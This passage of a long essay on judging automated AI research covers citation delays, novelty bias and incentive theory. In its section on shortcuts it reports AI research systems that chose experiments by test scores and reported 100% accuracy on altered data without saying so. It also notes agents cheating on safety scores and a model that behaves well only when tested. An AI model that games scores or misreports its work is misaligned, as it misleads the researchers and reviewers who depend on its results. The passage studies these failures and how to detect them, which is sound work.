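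Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rates them all as shallow or moderate. Recent records set by people alone have similar ratings, and four cases are too few to compare the two groups. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which nobody else had spotted. The fix improved that code, but it would help other projects only if they had the same bug.

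## How long lasting contributions take to show

Year-by-year citation records for millions of older papers show roughly how long people have taken to adopt valuable scientific results. For most papers, citations in the first few years are a good guide to later citations. Unusual papers are more likely to be exceptions, so early citations are a less reliable way to judge automated research that aims to produce something unusual.

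### What the first years reveal

*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) counts the citations that papers from 2016 received in each later year, covering 3,710 papers on language processing and just over a million in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The table gives the correlation between a paper's citations in an early year and its citations in 2023.

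| Year of the early count | Years after publication | Language processing | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Under the normal model used earlier, the language-processing figures would mean that one could pick the more cited of two papers about 72% of the time after one year, 81% after three and 92% after five. These percentages are rough because citation counts are far more skewed than a normal distribution, so a few very highly cited papers can dominate a correlation.

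The five-year figure also looks better than it should, because it comes from a forecast only two years ahead, from 2021 to 2023. A forecast of citations in 2036 would surely be worse. But each figure uses a single year's count, and adding up all the citations so far would probably give a steadier forecast.

About 265,000 of the biomedical papers had no citations in the year after publication, and they averaged 1.4 citations in their fourth year. The roughly 21,000 papers with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 in their fourth year.

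Early signs other than citations can help predict a paper's long-term impact. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact*, followed 293,538 publications by researchers in Italy for 11 years. Along with early citations, the number of people who had saved a paper in Mendeley, a program for organising references, was a significant predictor of its later citations. Funding and free access mattered mainly in the short term, so very early citation counts partly reflect who paid for the work and how easily people could read it.

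### A model of how citations grow

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to forecast each paper's whole citation history. In their model, a paper's chance of receiving another citation is the product of three things:

- its fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to it
- the number of citations it already has, since people are more likely to come across a well-known paper
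- an ageing term, which eventually falls as the paper's ideas become old news

From this they derive the number of citations a paper has after time t:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ) ÷ σ

Here m is the average number of references in a paper, set at 30, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to others. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. μ determines how soon the citations arrive, and σ determines how long they keep coming.

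When a paper is very old, Φ reaches 1 and its citation total becomes 30 × (e^λ − 1). A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations and a paper with λ = 2 with about 192. This total doesn't depend on timing, so a paper that gains citations slowly at first should eventually catch up with a faster one of equal fitness.

Wang, Song and Barabási compared papers from three journals of very different prestige. Papers with a fitness of about 1 had different citation counts after two to four years but similar counts after 20 years. The method partly produces this similarity, because it estimates fitness from a paper's citation history. They also found that papers with equal counts after two years diverged later, which the method does not guarantee.

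Each forecast used values of λ, μ and σ fitted to a paper's first five years of citations to calculate a range for its citation count at year 30. For physics papers from the 1960s, 93.5% of the actual counts fell within the range. This is impressive for a forecast 25 years ahead, but such a range can still be too wide to show which of two papers will matter more.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) challenged this result in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. They repeated the analysis and got implausible parameters for 14.75% of papers, including values of λ above 10. With λ = 10, the formula gives about 660,000 citations in total, far more than any paper had received. They concluded that the model's forecasts were worse than those based simply on a paper's short-term citations.

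*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributes the problem to overfitting. Extreme parameter values can fit a few years of noisy citation counts by chance, and regularisation prevents this by penalising such values. The response also maintains that the model beats the simpler method with or without regularisation.

It's hard to say which side of this exchange was right, but the answer matters less than it might seem for judging new research. The simple method that may or may not beat the model is itself an early citation count, so both sides relied on early counts to predict later ones. This is the strongest evidence in favor of predicting impact early.

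The model's creators acknowledge that it can't predict a "second act", such as the new interest in old superconductivity papers after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. They also found that early and late citations correlate for most papers, but not among those with the most citations in the long run, which are the papers an evaluator would most like to find.

### Novel papers start slowly

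Jian Wang, who led the challenge to the model, also worked on a study of why some papers start slowly. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured the novelty of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 by looking at the journals they cited. (The study appeared in a journal in 2017.)

The measure defines a paper's novelty as the weighted total of the new journal pairs in its references. A pair is new if no earlier paper has cited both journals, for example one on bird navigation and another on error-correcting codes. A new pair gets more weight if the two journals are usually cited alongside different sets of journals, since it then joins more distant areas of knowledge.

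Only 11% of the papers had any new pairs. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had new pairs but a lower score. They followed citations for 14 years and compared papers from the same field with similar numbers of authors and references. They called a paper a "big hit" if it was in the top 1% for citations in its field and year.

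Over the full 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being a big hit than ordinary ones. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. In the first three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

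A funder who picked the most cited papers after three years would have selected against highly novel papers, the group most likely to contain big hits. Even the oldest papers written entirely by AI systems are still at an age when highly novel work tends to look worse than ordinary work.

The delay may be partly due to where the citations come from. Highly novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. They also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those for comparable papers, which would have made them less visible at first.

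This way of measuring novelty is crude. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) explains that it assumes creative ideas show up as unusual combinations of cited literature. But a paper on a radically new algorithm may cite only the usual machine-learning conferences, and an unusual pair of references may not reflect a new idea. Highly novel papers were also riskier, as their citation counts were 15% more spread out than those of ordinary papers. Most highly novel papers never became hits, so a slow start does not by itself indicate quality.

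### Papers recognised decades late

Some papers take much longer than four years to attract many citations. Researchers who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if hardly anyone cites it for a long time and then many people do. Earlier studies set a minimum length of sleep, so the number of sleeping beauties they found depended on that choice. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided setting a minimum by using a score called the beauty coefficient, B.

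To calculate it, draw a straight line from a paper's citation count in its first year to its count in its best year. For every year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero). Then add up the results:

B = sum of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

Here is an invented paper that peaks at age five with 20 citations.

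| Age in years | Citations | Height of line | Gap | Gap ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The total, B, is 18. B would be 0 if the citations had risen steadily along the line, and negative if they had risen quickly and then levelled off. The paper "awakens" in the year when its count is furthest from the line, here at age four.

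Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers cited at least once. The scores vary continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. The top 1%, roughly 224,000 papers, scored 33.21 or higher.

That threshold is low enough that the top 1% must include many modest papers as well as great rediscoveries. For example, a paper with no citations until age ten, when it peaks at eight citations that year, scores 36. The extreme cases score in the thousands, and many of them became influential more than 50 years after publication.

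Long delays are uncommon. Citations to nearly 90% of papers had already dropped sharply from their best year, whatever the paper's delay score. But chance doesn't explain the long delays. Randomly reshuffling the citations among physics papers, while keeping them in chronological order, produced no score above 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

Researchers in other fields were mostly responsible for the late recognition of the top 1,000 "sleeping beauties", papers that went largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. For about 80% of them, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club received little attention for about 30 years. It became a standard example in network science after Girvan and Newman used its data to test an algorithm that finds groups in networks. No reviewer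 in 1977 could have foreseen this from the paper, because network science barely existed.

A low citation count doesn't always mean that nobody is using the work. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, has one of the highest scores for delayed recognition, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. But statisticians had been using the method for decades by then, often without citing Pearson, so the delay was largely in the credit.

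### Cases from machine learning

Word2vec is a well-known example of machine learning research that reviewers misjudged. The method represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* recounts that reviewers for the 2013 ICLR conference gave word2vec "strong reject" ratings, and that it won a Test of Time award from the NeurIPS conference ten years later.

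This account merges two papers. Papernotes' *Word2Vec* shows that the first appeared in ICLR's workshop track and the second at NeurIPS, both in 2013. The second won the award, and The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* reports that it had more than 40,000 citations by then.

The ICLR reviewers seem to have misjudged the first paper badly, but other researchers didn't. Word2vec cut training from weeks to about a day, and Papernotes describes it as a default part of almost every language-processing system of the 2010s. The ten-year gap exists because the award's rules require papers from a decade earlier, so it doesn't measure how long people took to see the method's value.

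Long short-term memory, a type of neural network that can carry information across a long sequence such as a sentence, is a better example of a real delay. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, but it became a standard tool only in the 2010s, when researchers had much faster processors and much more data. One of the papers that made it famous was *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which used it for translation in 2014. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) honoured that paper and one other for shaping the field. An evaluator who looked at long short-term memory in 2002, five years after its publication, would have missed most of its eventual influence.

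Capsule networks, by contrast, had excellent benchmark results and early citations, but both were poor guides to how much people would use the method. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published an influential version in 2017, designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. It achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits and was much better than an ordinary network at recognising overlapping digits. Hinton was already one of the most famous people in the field, the press covered the work widely, and other researchers cited it thousands of times. But capsule networks were slow and hard to scale up to larger images, and few developers use them today.

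Generative adversarial networks, the subject of the other paper honoured in 2024, are harder to classify. They train one network to produce images and a second to spot the fakes. They were the leading way to generate realistic images for several years, but diffusion models had largely replaced them by the time of the award. Whether the paper made a lasting contribution depends on whether one judges it by the systems people use now or by the research it inspired.

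People remember these cases because of how they turned out, so the cases can't show how often early judgements fail. The large citation studies are much better evidence on that question.

### Whether AI research moves faster now

Most of those studies cover older papers from many fields, and AI research may now have a shorter delay. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. For papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to do so fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. They think this is mainly because researchers began posting papers and code online before the conference.

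Some of this speed-up is an illusion, because the average includes only papers that have already reached 25 citations. If half of successful papers always took two years to reach 25 and the other half took six, the true average would be four years. But among papers that are three years old, only the faster half would have reached 25, so the average would appear to be two years even though nothing had changed. The field is also much larger than it was, which makes any fixed number of citations easier to reach.

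The bias should be smaller for papers from the 2010s, which have had longer to collect citations. Among the most cited fifth of computer vision papers, the average time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days in 2010 to 400 in 2019. That drop is probably too large to come from the bias alone.

AI researchers also cite newer work than they used to. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the average age of works cited in AI papers fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. The average is now even lower in some areas, such as research on reward models, which score the outputs of other models during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that 2025 papers on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, and that 62.2% of their citations went to papers less than two years old.

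A field's growth can make its references more recent on average, so a low average age doesn't prove that researchers forget old work faster. If a field doubles in size every two years, most of the papers available to cite are recent, and the average age of references would be low even if people chose among them at random. Nguyen and Eger likewise attribute the trend to how fast these fields produce new knowledge, and don't regard it as a bias.

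*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) comes closer to measuring how quickly contributions fall out of use. It followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. A classifier identified about a fifth of these papers as using a model in their research rather than only mentioning it, though it missed many cases. Use typically rose after a model's release, peaked and then declined.

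| Year of release | Years until use in science peaked |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 |

Trišović also measured a model's lifespan, the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later year of release. The data stop at the end of 2025, so they could not show a 2023 model peaking after four years, and the figures for the newest models may be too low. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. This doesn't remove the problem, but the trend also held when the analysis included only models of a minimum age.

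If AI papers follow the same pattern, a citation count two years after publication would cover more of a paper's active life than it did a decade ago, and total citations should become easier to forecast. Recognising a lasting contribution would not necessarily take less time, because when most work fades within two or three years, an evaluator has to wait at least that long to see which papers last.

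Language models also fall out of use faster than the ideas behind them. Scientists switch models when a better one comes out. They have replaced most of the models released in 2019, but the leading replacements still build on the transformer, a design from 2017.

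## What developers and their systems do when the score is the goal

A contribution can take four, ten or thirty years to prove its worth, but developers of automated research systems have to show progress much sooner. Customers and investors compare developers at each model release, usually using a table of benchmark scores. Inside a company, managers regularly decide which teams get more computing, and a team whose score is rising can justify its request more easily than a team with an unfinished idea. If developers also train a system on scores, or keep only its best-scoring attempts, nothing that happens after the run affects what the system learns.

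Developers may care a great deal about lasting science, but they have limited time and computing power, and using these to raise a score leaves less for other work.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why rewarding one part of a job can lead people to do the whole job worse. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans expected teachers to spend more time drilling the basic skills that the tests cover and less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

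The simplest version of the argument goes like this:

1. A worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The employer needs both.
2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of the measured task.
3. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker puts each extra hour wherever it pays more. An hour on the measured task earns the bonus, and an hour on the other earns nothing.
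4. The worker will do some of both only if they pay the same. Since the employer can't pay for what it can't measure, the bonus has to be zero.

If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for measured work, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point.

When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may still be right. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit is

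bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other. C₂₂ is how fast the worker's cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as they do more of it. If B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best bonus is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6, not 10. If B₂ were 30, the formula would give 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5, so the employer would do better to offer no bonus at all, even with a perfect measure.

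The ratio is negative if doing one task makes the other easier. At −0.5, the best bonus in the first case rises to 14. People who favour quick scores could accept the theory and argue that the ratio is negative in research, since the code and data a team prepares for a benchmark may also help it test stranger ideas. But a processor can run only one experiment at a time, so the two kinds of work compete for computing time.

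### Dividing a computing budget

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing, which it can use to tune its system for a benchmark or to pursue a risky project that will produce no score for years. Using x units for tuning raises the benchmark score by √x points, each with a long-term value of 1. Each unit used on the risky project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a breakthrough worth 100, which adds 0.1 to the expected value.

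Spending all 100 units on either tuning or the project gives an expected value of 10. The laboratory does better by tuning until another unit would add less than 0.1, the expected gain from spending that unit on the project. After x units of tuning, an extra unit adds about 1 ÷ (2√x), which equals 0.1 when x is 25. The best plan is therefore to spend 25 units on tuning, for 5 points, and 75 on the project, for a 7.5% chance of the breakthrough. The total expected value is 12.5.

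Suppose the team counts the breakthrough at only a fraction w of its value, perhaps because most members expect to change jobs before it happens. The team will then keep tuning until x = 25 ÷ w², or until the budget runs out.

| Weight on the breakthrough (w) | Units spent on tuning | Benchmark gain | Chance of breakthrough | Expected long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5.0 | 7.5% | 12.5 |
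| 0.8 | 39 | 6.3 | 6.1% | 12.3 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 8.3 | 3.1% | 11.4 |
| 0.5 or less | 100 | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |

A slight discount does little harm, but at a weight of 0.5 the benchmark gain doubles and the expected value falls by a fifth. Discounts also multiply. If the company counts the breakthrough at 0.8 of its value and the team counts it at 0.75 of the company's figure, the weight falls to 0.6. For a system that learns only from scores at the end of a run, the breakthrough's weight is zero.

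The mistake would be hard to notice from outside. A laboratory that divided its budget in the best way would produce no breakthrough 92.5% of the time and would gain half as much on the benchmark as a rival that only tuned.

In the same example, if the breakthrough were worth 50 instead of 100, it would be best to spend the whole budget on tuning for the benchmark. The case for risky work therefore depends on how much a breakthrough would be worth. Nobody can measure that in advance, so it is easy to neglect or exaggerate.

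### Scientists who had more time

One way to give late results more weight is to give researchers longer contracts. The best evidence on whether this works comes from biomedical scientists in the United States, most of whom depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years. According to MIT News, the money stops immediately if the grant is not renewed.

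Mario Capecchi applied for such a grant in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. Capecchi spent nearly all the money on it. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

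The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, instead funds individual scientists and lets them change direction whenever they like. Appointments usually last five years, and scientists who lose theirs get two more years of funding while they look for other money. For renewal, they submit only their five best papers. The first review is lenient. About 15.5% of the scientists lost their appointment then, and how much they had achieved made no clear difference to who did. At the second review, 28.3% lost theirs, and achievement did affect the outcome.

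*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still relied on ordinary grants. The researchers dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed up to 2006.

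By the preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the top 5% for citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. Hughes scientists also failed more, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers from the same year, than anything they had written before the appointment. The topics of their papers also changed more.

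These benefits took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the Hughes scientists and the prizewinners published at about the same rate, and the prizewinners may even have been slightly ahead. A funder that compared the groups at that point would have concluded that the long contracts made no difference.

The main doubt is that the institute may simply have picked people who were about to do great work. Several facts count against the simplest form of this objection. After weighting, the two groups had similar trends before the appointments. Universities nominate candidates and have few places to fill, so adventurous scientists can't just apply. And the jury's skill at picking winners would not explain the extra failures. But Azoulay and colleagues accept that the jury may have recognised people who were going to take more risks anyway.

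Even if the appointments caused the difference, the length of the contracts may not be why. Hughes scientists also had more money, more freedom and better advice, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The study also measures success by citations, so it can't show whether the extra highly cited papers were the most useful ones.

The theory behind the study comes from earlier work by Manso, which recommends tolerating early failure, rewarding late success and promptly telling people how they are doing. Quick scores are useful for that last purpose, but they do harm when used to decide who keeps their funding. A laboratory could follow this advice with a team by giving it several years of computing and judging it at the end on a few of its best results, but not with a model, which the laboratory will probably replace within months.

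### Shortcuts in automated research systems

Unlike a person chasing a bonus, an automated research system may take shortcuts without knowing what was really wanted, simply because its developers built it to keep whatever scores well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for shortcuts in two open-source systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

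The researchers invented a task so that the underlying models could not have memorised good answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the row is acceptable. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that learned to tell acceptable rows from the others. In four controlled tests, the researchers gave the systems chances to make a method look better than it was.

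In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from very easy to very hard. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when given only the names. When it was also given the best existing score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Choosing easier datasets makes the final accuracy look high but leaves less room to improve on existing methods.

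To test for data leakage, meaning the use of test answers during training, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system that had not seen the answers could then score at most about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system had seen the answers, but in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar twice. Its papers did not mention the change, and those of The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either, so a reader would have taken the results as scores on the original test.

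To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added errors to the test data that lowered one version more than the other. A system that selected metrics to make its method look better would report whichever version was higher. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions instead. When the shape version came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not it was higher. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used measures of its own choice instead of either version. The researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse.

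The test of selective reporting gave the clearest evidence of score-seeking. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data, then use the test data once, at the end. In both systems, the step that picks the most promising of several experiments has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score, and the worst had the best.

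| Experiment the system picked | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Swapping the test scores led The AI Scientist v2 to pick the worst experiment about half the time, which shows that it was using those scores to choose.

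The size of the test is the main factor in how much this inflates a published result. If their errors are independent, the best of five equally good methods will score about 1.16 standard deviations too high by luck. At 70% accuracy, that is about half a percentage point on a test with 10,000 examples and about 2.4 points on one with 500. Trying 100 methods on the smaller test would raise the best score by about 5 points.

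The four tests suggest a mixture of carelessness and score-seeking. Picking experiments by their test results raises a score, but taking the first four items on a list or following the order of the instructions doesn't. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so newer systems may be less careless. But better models wouldn't fix the selection step as long as developers give it access to the test results.

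### Finding the shortcuts afterwards

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could find such problems. For each of the four, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the problem, and asked a language model to identify those that did. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the system's logs and code. The improvement was largest for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%. Some problems were too rare to study, so the researchers had inserted them into projects by hand, and these may have been easier to find than natural ones.

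A conference that used this method would still get many false alarms. With the logs and code, the model caught 78.3% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. It could help human reviewers decide where to look, but it is too inaccurate to reject papers by itself. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for automated research. That would at least let reviewers see how many experiments a system ran before it reported one.

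Another approach is to keep changing the test. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Abyss Stare Back*, argue that a capable system will eventually learn to pass any fixed test without learning what the test was for. They cite a search for new activation functions, small components of neural networks, that found candidates that did well by exploiting statistical quirks of the test setup but did worse elsewhere.

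In the researchers' own experiment, an AI system tries to improve the formula that measures a model's errors during training. The model has to recognise shapes in images. Each type of shape usually appears on its own type of background in both the training and validation images, so a model can get a high score by looking at the background. A second AI system studies each new formula and makes test images to expose its weaknesses. It may move a circle onto the background that usually goes with squares, or draw only a faint outline, but a person must still be able to recognise the shape. A formula passes only if it stays within limits set in advance for several kinds of error, including errors on the hardest images.

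The standard formula scores 94.2% on the validation images and 43.8% on the harder ones, then drops to 31.6% after another round of new images. The winning formula scores 93.8% on the validation images and 54.4% on the harder ones. On a fixed test, the standard formula would have won by 0.4 percentage points. The table labels these figures "predicted", but the text presents them as results, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence.

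The results on ordinary image collections don't have that problem. The winning formula beat the standard one in all 13 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in 12 of them, and the results are given without margins of error. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a similar standard for agents that analyse existing data: they should mainly search for ways a claim could fail.

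A test that keeps changing is harder to win with a trick, but it doesn't make the developer wait for long-term value or reward a team for a project that has nothing to test yet.

### Which research gets automated first

The same incentives affect which parts of science people hand over to AI. When a program can grade a model's attempts, developers can train the model on huge numbers of them. Models should therefore improve fastest on such work, which gives scientists a reason to use them for it. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's analysis found that scientists use AI most where the model already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest.

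Ease of scoring can't fully explain what people use AI for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and a program can't reliably grade either. People also use AI for tedious work and for work they can check themselves.

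Liao and colleagues found that scientists looking for a new direction often ask an AI system to suggest one. A model's training could therefore influence which questions people study, even where people do all the research.

Faster work at the start of a project also creates a backlog later. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Gamble's interview with one of the study's leaders, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), reports that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. These results are self-reported, and Google, which sells AI, led the study. But they fit what others have found. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*,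 reports that AI helps less in the laboratory, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when it runs more tests. Suppose a group thinks of 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8, so its backlog grows by 24 a year. With AI, it thinks of 15 and tests 9, which means it completes 12 more tests a year but its backlog grows by 72. The group has to choose which 9 of each month's 15 ideas to test, and the quickest way is to rank them by a simulation or a language model's rating. Immediate metrics would then determine what gets tested, even in fields where the tests themselves take months. This might also favour safer questions, since a model's assessment is usually more accurate when an idea resembles earlier work.

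Holmstrom and Milgrom's work also offers a more hopeful view of this division of labour. They asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers, and concluded that one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weak rewards. Neither worker then has to choose between a well-rewarded task and a poorly rewarded one. A laboratory could do this by using AI systems for problems with a clear score and leaving the vaguer ones to scientists on fixed salaries.

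Giving one kind of task to AI systems and the other to scientists works only if the laboratory can separate the two and the scientists keep their share of the money and computing. If managers move computing every quarter to whichever group shows more progress, the scientists will lose it to the AI systems. The managers will then be choosing between a task that is rewarded and one that isn't.

### Safety research

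Safety research could suffer if developers prefer work on capabilities, which shows up in the scores that customers compare. It could also suffer if they favor safety problems that have a benchmark over those that don't.

Several public benchmarks measure how often a model flatters its users, so a team can show within days that it has reduced the problem. Another team might study whether a much more capable model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. That question may matter more, but no ordinary score can settle it, because such a model would also pass the tests.

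The reply is that more and more safety research can be scored. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, a problem that, until recently, few people would have expected a program to grade progress on. In August, they worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour. Once a safety problem has a good score, it can compete with capability work for computing power, and agents can try hundreds of solutions. On this view, the lack of a score is a reason to design one. Some of the agents cheated, and the agents' ideas tended to narrow, but they still scored far higher than people had.

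The theory of multiple tasks suggests that a new score draws effort away from everything that doesn't have one, including other safety research. Suppose a laboratory spends 60 units of computing on capabilities, 20 on safety problems with a score and 20 on safety problems without one. A new safety benchmark then attracts 15 more units to scored safety work. If 10 of them come from capabilities and 5 from the unscored problems, total safety work rises from 40 units to 50, while unscored safety work falls from 20 to 15. If all 15 come from the unscored problems, total safety work stays at 40 and unscored safety work falls to 5. It's hard to tell which case is closer to the truth, because laboratories publish little about how they divide their computing.

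A laboratory could protect the unscored problems with a fixed budget that doesn't depend on results elsewhere, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a fixed wage. The Howard Hughes results suggest waiting about five years before judging such work. But models are improving so quickly that some safety questions may need an answer sooner, and for those a flawed early score may be better than waiting for a reliable one.

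## Whether reviewers can recognise lasting work at once

If an automatic score misses much of what makes research valuable, an obvious remedy is to have a person or a model judge the work. Such a judge can notice that a benchmark gain is trivial or that an odd result deserves a second look. How well this works may depend on what the judge knows. Most reviewers read only the finished paper, some also check the code, and a few people have spent months on the same question. When the ideas are untested, the judge has no results to consider.

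### What passing peer review certifies

In the best-known attempt to put automated research through peer review, Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts produced by The AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, 2026). The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

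The scores show that three reviewers found the paper good enough for a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The main conference accepted 32%, and the developers' own researchers concluded that none of the three manuscripts met its standard. The workshop would accept about two of every three typical submissions, so one acceptance out of three is slightly below average. The workshop also specialised in negative results, and the accepted paper reported one.

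People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but didn't edit the manuscripts. The result therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer could submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

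Reviewers also often disagree. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Kirgis and colleagues note that reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers in a second round of reviewing. Reviewers typically spend a few hours on a paper, and their main task is to decide whether it is sound and interesting enough to publish now, not whether anyone will use it in five years.

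### Automated reviewers

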